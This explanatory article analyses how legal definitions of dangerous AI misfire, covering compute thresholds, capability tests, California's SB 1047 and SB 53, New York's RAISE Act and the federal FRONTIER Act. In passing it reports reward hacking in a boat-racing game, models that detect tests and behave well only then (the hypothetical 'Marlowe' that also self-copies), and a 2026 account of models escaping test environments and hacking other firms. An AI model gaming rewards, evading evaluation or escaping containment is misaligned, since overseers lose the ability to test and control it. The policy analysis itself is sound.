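The article borrows its main idea from AI engineering. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, a proxy that was easier to program. The boat circled to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire, and never finished the course. A legal rule can go wrong in the same way, because it has a purpose, a text, and an effect once officials and courts apply it. The article uses the term "governance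 misspecification" for cases where a proxy in the text fails and the rule's effect doesn't serve its purpose as a result. A rule can be wrong in a few cases without being misspecified, as every speed limit is for some drivers.

### A missile and a music player

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The Soviet Union was already testing a missile that entered an orbital path, then fired a rocket to leave it before completing one circuit. The missile could approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars faced north, towards the shortest route for ordinary missiles. On the article's reading, an object is not "in orbit" until it has circled the Earth once, so the missile was legal. US defense secretary Robert McNamara publicly took the same view that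 November. The United States eventually extended its warning systems to detect such missiles. In 1979 the two governments signed an arms treaty that banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name, though the US Senate never approved it.

The other case is about home taping, which record companies thought was illegal and recorder makers thought was legal. Congress settled the matter in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which let people copy music at home but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected digital tape to become the standard home format, and it wrote detailed rules for devices that could copy a "digital musical recording". Its definition of that phrase excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, so it excluded music on any hard drive.

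Digital tape never caught on, but in 1998 a company began selling the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer. The record industry sued under the Audio Home Recording Act, and a federal appeals court ruled for the company in 1999. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, because any recorder could escape it by passing the music through a computer first, but they thought the wording left them no choice.

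The gap may have come from political bargaining rather than the overconfident drafting that the article blames. According to the court's opinion, the Rio's maker said that computers were excluded under a negotiated compromise that kept the computer industry from fighting the bill, and the record companies did not dispute this. If so, better lawyers would not have closed the gap, because the bill would then have lost the votes it needed.

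The article suggests that drafters use fewer proxies, state the rule's purpose in its text, and tell courts to interpret every provision in that light. It also suggests requiring regular reviews, although many agencies treat these as a formality, and letting an agency update the rule quickly. In 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to fall just under the limits. A year later the department rewrote the rule to cover the redesigned chips. Faster updates would have helped the recording act more than a statement of purpose, since the judges already understood the act's purpose and still followed its definition.

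### Five kinds of definition

Lawmakers and campaigners have tried at least five ways to identify a dangerous AI system. The table gives an example of a text that uses each one. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

| Basis | Text | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | California's SB 53 (2025) | A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind |
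| Training compute | EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Training compute | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Reports due above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Training compute | Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025) | Training above 10^24 operations banned |
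| Tested capability | US Executive Order 14110 | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons |
| Developer size | California's SB 53 | Heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Evaluator's judgment | EU AI Act | The European Commission may designate a model below the compute line |

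SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its outcome test then determines which risks they have to assess. A company can therefore find out whether the law applies to it without having to predict a disaster. Used alone, an outcome test misses a model whose developer sincerely believes it is safe, and it can include almost any source of knowledge. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues discuss an MIT exercise in which chatbots told students without scientific training how someone might start a pandemic, and report finding substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. An official applying an outcome test would have to decide whether to count everything a chatbot reveals or only what it adds to public sources.

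Compute is much easier to establish. A developer chooses its compute budget before training starts, and an auditor can check the total afterwards. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, describe two ways to estimate it. An auditor can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Or the auditor can work from the model, for which a common approximation is

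compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the American one.

Compute thresholds also exempt most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Its proposed threshold would rise over time so that it continued to cover only those runs. The EU has not raised its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months, and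 that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and governments had asked for one. Drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. Both figures can be right, since one company may release several models, but each model brings its own duties.

A compute threshold can include harmless systems. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) gives the example of climate modeling, which needs a lot of computing. The EU avoids this problem by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models, but the American order applied to any model above its threshold. A threshold can also miss small models that are dangerous. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who ran a drug-discovery model on their own server and told it to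 look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Capability tests come closer to what lawmakers care about, but the American order set no score that counted as "high" performance. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability rule cannot prevent the training of a dangerous one. Test results can also mislead. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that some of GPT-4's training data accidentally included questions from standard tests. A model can also score badly because the tester gave it less time or fewer tools than a customer would.

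A revenue threshold is easy to verify and spares small firms paperwork, but revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring smaller developers above the compute line to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Larger developers must also publish and follow a safety plan. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that researchers at the Commission have proposed counting a model's users instead. This would help with harms that spread through widespread use, but it would miss a model that one laboratory uses in secret.

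Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what it must consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. This lets officials cover a dangerous model that every fixed measure misses, if they learn about it. The drawback, as Schauer saw with "ensure safe driving", is that officials decide what the rule is, so a developer cannot be sure in advance whether it is covered.

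### What has happened to compute thresholds

American officials had trouble with computing limits long before AI companies did. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The rule stayed in force until 2006, although *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that many people had long considered it ineffective.

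*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why AI compute thresholds are also losing accuracy. The research group Epoch AI wrote it with staff of Google DeepMind, whose models the thresholds cover. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, used 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Three changes have weakened the link between total training compute and what a model can do.

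Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, can greatly improve a model with relatively little extra compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks was its base model. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail about its R1-Zero model, whose score on a mathematics contest rose from 10 to 71 percent with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A regulator who added up the training operations would have seen an increase of about 20 percent.

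Distillation, the second change, trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. Regulators typically count only the student's training, so a company can train one very large model and sell smaller copies that fall below the threshold. Companies also use models to write training text for other models, and the EU counts the compute spent on this, though the American order did not.

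The third change is that a model can now do better by working longer on each question, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the American one counted this run-time compute. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

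*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training and run-time compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, using a hundred times less training compute and a hundred times more run-time compute would leave the result unchanged. The formula would be hard to use in law because a model's training compute is settled by the time it is released, but customers decide how long to run it. A regulator would have to supervise the cloud companies that run the models as well as the developers. Ansari concluded that the technology for 15 of 20 possible run-time controls is already in commercial use. None of the controls was adequate against a determined state, and anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it to remove the controls inside it.

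These changes matter less for a threshold that selects models for closer examination, since Epoch AI still expects the most capable models to be among those that use the most compute. Fixed thresholds work much less well for a ban. A reporting threshold has to rise as the industry grows, but a ban's threshold has to fall as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^25 operations today would then take 10^24 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting ban would also have to restrict some AI research.

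### Can a law ban an outcome?

Some campaigners want governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction. She argues that such a rule could not apply until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants lawmakers to ban precursors instead, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She also wants strict liability, under which a company that crosses the line is liable regardless of intent or care. Otherwise, she expects companies to treat an AGI ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying just inside the wording while getting perhaps 80 percent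 of what the law was meant to prevent.

Her point about timing is too strong. Montana could still prosecute reckless drivers who had not hit anyone, and a law could likewise forbid companies from creating a serious risk of catastrophe. That risk would be hard to prove. Courts know a lot about which kinds of driving cause crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, and the company's experts would dispute the government's estimate.

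Her legal models also differ in precision. Most of the nuclear figures she cites are not bans. She is right that the EU's privacy law can punish poor security before any breach, but the duty is to take "appropriate" measures, and the EU's top court held in 2023 that a fine requires at least negligence. Makers of defective products are strictly liable in Europe, but only after someone suffers damage. American export controls fit her argument best. The government lists the restricted goods, and an exporter who ships one without a license faces civil penalties whatever the motive. This form of strict liability removes the argument about intent only because the list already defines what is restricted.

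Hernandez expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which covers selling and using certain systems but not building them. The Act's rules on general-purpose models reach further, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they may apply to models a company never releases. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them since August 2026.

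The capability ban Hernandez wants would still come late, because a regulator can test a model for self-replication only after someone has trained it. Barnett thinks that may be too late. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. To prevent a model from being built, a government has to regulate what goes into it, so Barnett's plan limits training compute. Hernandez regards compute as a blunt proxy that companies will learn to get around.

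Another reader of Hernandez's essay objected that a campaign slogan doesn't have to contain the legal definition. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 had a short name, but its text listed particular models and features and prohibited magazines holding more than ten rounds. Despite this detail, another reader argued, the ban mostly targeted rifles that looked military and left equally powerful hunting rifles legal. A further objection was that many proposals to ban AGI already use hardware limits, such as a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hernandez conceded that her description of the proposals had been too broad, but she thought campaigners should have a specific answer ready when a legislator asks for one.

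Hernandez's essay was partly a reply to a post by a writer known as TsviBT, who had asked whether vague definitions of AGI are really a problem when the law uses vague terms all the time. Murder, for example, depends on intent, which no one can observe. Hernandez answered that society survives a mistaken murder verdict but might not survive a mistake about AGI. A reader who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its boundaries unclear, deciding case by case whether a company has violated the spirit of the law and publishing non-binding answers to companies' questions. Hernandez doubted that this would work against companies that could move dangerous projects abroad. Dickinson argues more broadly in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal principles, applied by courts one dispute at a time, outlast statutes written for a particular technology. But he relies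 heavily on lawsuits over past harm, which would be little help if the harm were irreversible.

One reader suggested banning every system except those that developers could show to be incapable of AGI, such as models trained only on protein structures. Someone objected that the same method would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. A third person replied that exemptions for nuclear weapons would be easy to write, since nothing that weighs under a kilogram or follows a 1925 design can be one. Physicists can write those exemptions because they know how much material a bomb needs. Nobody has a comparable figure for AGI, and a model trained on narrow data can still be dangerous, as the drug-discovery model showed.

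The most serious problem with precise precursors is that people work around fixed measures. Wang and Barocas describe how seed companies responded to European rules on crops made with recombinant DNA by turning to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Volkswagen wrote software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during it. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, and Issues in Science and Technology warns that a model may adapt to the test without any engineer programming it to. The magazine recommends using several measures at once, choosing evaluators with different incentives, and giving every testing scheme an expiry date. Those precautions are sensible for a reporting rule, but an AGI ban that lapsed whenever a legislature failed to renew its tests would be much riskier.

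### One clause, three definitions

Suppose a legislature wants an agency to approve dangerous AI systems before their release. The clause reads, "No person may release a covered system without the agency's approval." The drafters consider three definitions of a covered system:

- **Version A, outcome:** a system that could cause the deaths of more than 50 people.
- **Version B, compute:** a system trained with more than 10^26 operations.
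- **Version C, capability:** a system that, in the agency's tests, enables a non-expert to complete a task on a list of weapons-making tasks, or copies itself to another computer without permission.

They test each version of the definition on four imaginary systems. Stormcast is a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Sparrow is an assistant distilled from a much stronger model. Its own training used only 5 × 10^24 operations, but after hours of reasoning it can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Capsid, trained on genetic sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations, helps trained virologists design viruses that spread more easily. Marlowe is an agent trained with 4 × 10^26 operations that can copy itself between computers but behaves well whenever it detects a test.

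| System | A: outcome | B: compute | C: capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormcast (harmless) | Covered, if a missed hurricane counts | Covered | Not covered |
| Sparrow (dangerous) | Disputed | Not covered | Covered, if testers give it hours to reason |
| Capsid (dangerous) | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered, because its users are experts |
| Marlowe (dangerous) | Disputed, with no test result as evidence | Covered | Not covered |

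Version A might cover all four systems, but only after the agency had decided what "could" means. If the penalty were criminal, a developer could argue, as Rudy Stanko did, that nobody had said in advance what was illegal. Version B requires approval for Stormcast, the weather model, and misses two of the three dangerous systems. Version C correctly leaves out Stormcast, but the only dangerous system it covers is Sparrow. Removing the word "non-expert" would bring in Capsid, along with a lot of ordinary laboratory software.

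The drafters could combine B and C and add the American order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. The law would then cover all four systems, including Stormcast, which is the only one that doesn't need to be covered. Exempting single-purpose models, as the EU does, would exclude Stormcast, but it would also exclude Capsid. It would be better to let a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold show that the model is harmless. The EU AI Act lets companies make a similar argument about systemic risk.

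How much the mistake over Stormcast matters depends on what the clause requires. A notification rule would only make developers file a form, but a ban on covered systems would deprive the public of a weather forecast. Marlowe is a harder case because only the compute threshold covers it. Someone could distill it into a smaller model that also detects tests, and the combined definition would miss that model. To cover it, the agency would need the power to designate a system based on other evidence, such as an incident report or a warning from an employee.

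## What happened when AI safety proposals were written as bills?

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to bring a clause of this kind to a vote. State Senator Scott Wiener, a former deputy city attorney, introduced it in February 2024. In California, outside organizations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that they help write it and then lobby for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and the California arm of the Economic Security Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on the bill, so the safety field supplied some of the legal skill.

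### From "exclude the possibility" to "reasonable care"

The first version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that performed as well. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill many people. A developer that could not would have had to write a safety protocol, guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and certify its compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

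Critics objected that nobody can rule out a capability in a model that does not exist yet, and Wiener changed the wording twice. By the summer, the bill required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August he replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk.

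Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence that a statement is true, so a developer who gives it is vouching for a result. "Reasonable care", the test in ordinary negligence cases, concerns conduct. If a developer checks a model with the best methods available, finds nothing dangerous and releases it, and a terrorist then uses it to make a nerve agent, the assurance was wrong, but the developer may well have taken reasonable care.

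The final text listed factors for a judge to consider in deciding this, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. Montana's speed law also gave judges a list of factors, but Rudy Stanko had no written plan to compare with his driving, whereas an AI developer would have written its own in advance.

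The move to "reasonable care" answered a legal objection, though it also suited the industry. The other main amendments of August 2024 came mostly from bargaining. Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it, and he accepted many of its requests. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and stopped the state attorney general from seeking fines before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress.

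The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not claim that the bill was unenforceable or unconstitutional. Exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the duty of care, so the threshold was probably not what mattered most to him.

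### Publishing a plan

After the veto, Newsom asked a small group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

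SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety plan, but lets them decide whether the plan is good enough. If a developer breaks its plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of that revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have set the maximum at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

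In New York, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores, a computer scientist, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, a lawyer. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California had given up a similar rule. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

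That December, the newsletter Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the New York bill's entire text with the wording of California's SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Hochul did so here. The sponsors kept a few provisions that SB 53 lacks, including an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. They lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

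The Illinois legislature went further than both states in the spring of 2026 with SB 315. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the bill differs mainly in requiring independent third-party audits. California's legislature had passed an audit requirement in SB 1047 and dropped one from SB 53. The idea soon reached Congress.

### The federal trade

Many in Congress were more interested in stopping state AI laws than in copying them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have applied duties much like California's to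 the whole country and added audits. In exchange, for three years it would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Some in the industry objected to what the draft required in exchange for preemption, including audits and data-sharing they considered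 aggressive, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the AI safety part of the draft over seven weeks and introduced it in late July as the FRONTIER Act. In their announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, the sponsors credited stakeholder feedback for the narrower preemption. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but wanted more, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

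The table compares the July bill with the state texts. RAISE appears in the form that Hochul accepted.

| | SB 1047, as passed (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 and RAISE, as signed (2025) | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending |
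| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements |
| Who evaluates | The developer and a yearly outside auditor | The developer | A yearly outside auditor, plus a licensed evaluator for the largest developers |
| Who can block a model, and on what test | A court, if the attorney general shows a violation | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
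| Court review | A judge decides the case | A judge decides on penalties | A judge can overturn a final order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" |
| Effect on state law | Not applicable | Not applicable | Overrides state rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Start date | January 2025, with audits from 2026 | January 2026 for SB 53, January 2027 for RAISE | Blocking power at once; safety plans after a year |

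### What the July bill would have done

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a reportable incident better than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft or loss of control of a frontier model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops that condition for both. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The difference became important in the summer of 2026, when, as one member of Congress later described it, AI companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. Under SB 53, a developer might not have had to report such an episode if nobody was physically hurt, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

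FRONTIER also changed who counts as a large developer. SB 53 uses only revenue, while FRONTIER uses both revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. This covers companies that spend heavily before they sell much. But because a developer must pass both tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would be in neither group. It would still have to report incidents and publish information about new models, though it would not need a safety plan or an auditor.

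A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, but the July text of FRONTIER defines affiliates carelessly. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas SB 53 covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, FRONTIER's definition excludes a rich company that owns an AI laboratory directly, so that company's revenue does not count. A judge might refuse to read the clause that way, but the judges in the MP3 player case followed a definition even though it left the act they were applying with almost no effect.

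Another clause lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official must set the threshold at a level that includes the models that present catastrophic risk, and must take advances in efficiency into account, even though those advances are a reason to lower it.

The bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions and has no section setting up an office. It lets the official charge large developers a fee, but only to pay for the registration system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong commentary, is about this problem. The official would have to write regulations within 180 days of the bill's passage on safety plans, the licensing of evaluators, and which changes to a model or plan are big enough to matter. The June draft had included a subtitle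 on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests AI models. Congressional staff had asked the Center for AI Policy which department should house an AI safety office. This bill names a department but doesn't provide the staff or the money.

### Evaluators with a license

For very large developers, the bill relies on "independent verification organizations", private evaluators that the Under Secretary licenses. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI safety in 2019. The nonprofit Fathom supported the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing evaluators is more flexible than writing detailed technical standards into a statute, because the evaluators can change their methods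 as the models change.

The evaluator has access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and it reports at least every six months. It assesses whether the developer has reached an acceptable level of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator believes that a model will save 10,000 lives through better medicine and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model passes. Another evaluator could fail the same model by giving more weight to the worst case, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of such a disaster.

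The developer chooses and pays its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. To offset this, the bill would require an evaluator to show that it is independent of the industry. An evaluator would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have to report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent. But an evaluator would have little to lose besides its license, because people injured in an AI disaster could sue it only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

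The start of the evaluation duty is also uncertain, because it begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization with the capacity to do the work. Late licensing rules would delay the duty, and if no suitable organization applies, it never begins. Federal deadlines of this kind often slip, as the one for the DNA screening policy did.

### How the blocking power works

Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model under the July bill, and the procedure has strict deadlines. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The longest version of what follows looks like this:

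1. Day 0: the developer receives the order and must stop or restrict the model as directed.
2. Day 10: the developer's last chance to ask the department for a hearing.
3. Day 40: the department's deadline for deciding the case, if the developer asked on day 10.
4. Day 45: the provisional order expires.
5. Day 135: a final order expires, if the Secretary issued it on day 45.

The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on current facts. But the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Secretary has not issued a final order by the end of day 45, any further order requires new evidence. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

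Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore shut down a company's main product for up to 45 days on a "preliminary determination" without convincing a judge. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, rather than deciding independently how dangerous the model is.

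The power is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the Secretary could argue that a model qualifies today because it might cause a disaster in several years. The definition also doesn't mention benefits, so the Secretary could block a model even if its evaluator was satisfied that its benefits outweighed its risks.

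An order also applies to copies and modified versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would close the distillation gap in the compute threshold, but only after the Secretary had issued an order against the larger model.

In exchange, the sponsors limited the executive branch. The procedure is the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an agency that tried to do so under another law.

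### What states would have kept

The July bill would have prevented states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, but the bill doesn't define "new". SB 53 was already in force, so California could have argued that the law's duties were not new. Trahan's summary would have supported the opposing argument, but a judge need not follow a sponsor's summary.

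This preemption was narrower than the June version, but it had no three-year limit. It would also have taken effect before the federal duties that were to replace the state ones. A company could have stopped following SB 53 on the day the bill became law, and it would have had a year to publish a federal safety plan.

Under FRONTIER, states could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children from it and enforced general laws that do not single out AI developers. They might also have been able to ban dangerous models, since a ban is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. On that reading, FRONTIER would have overridden the RAISE Act that Hochul signed, but not the ban on unreasonably risky releases that she had removed from it.

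### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic was meanwhile showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the two bills clause by clause and thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker than FRONTIER.

Anthropic's draft also required outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and the government would not license them or set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The developer chooses and pays the evaluator under either bill, but an evaluator under FRONTIER can lose its license. Bullock's objection also applies to part of FRONTIER, because the yearly auditor that a merely "large"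 developer hires must be competent and have no financial interest in the company, but needs no license.

The second difference was who could stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department had to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Suppose the government's scientists think a model could help terrorists make a virus and the company's scientists disagree, both with reasonable arguments. Under FRONTIER's test, the government probably wins because its decision had a sensible basis. Under Anthropic's, a judge, usually with no training in virology or machine learning, has to decide which scientists are right.

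The timing of an order matters at least as much as deference. A FRONTIER order would take effect immediately, and the company would have to argue for it to be lifted. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the government had won in court. The ozone negotiators faced a similar choice and agreed that later cuts would apply unless the parties voted otherwise.

The draft also required the court to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin, who had moved to Encode since his work on SB 1047, pointed out that it did not mention the harm from leaving the model in use. The government would still have to prove the danger to the judge. But courts normally weigh the harm on both sides when deciding whether to block something, and if the statute listed only one side, the company could argue that Congress meant to leave out the other.

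Like FRONTIER, the draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. It would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, thought that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

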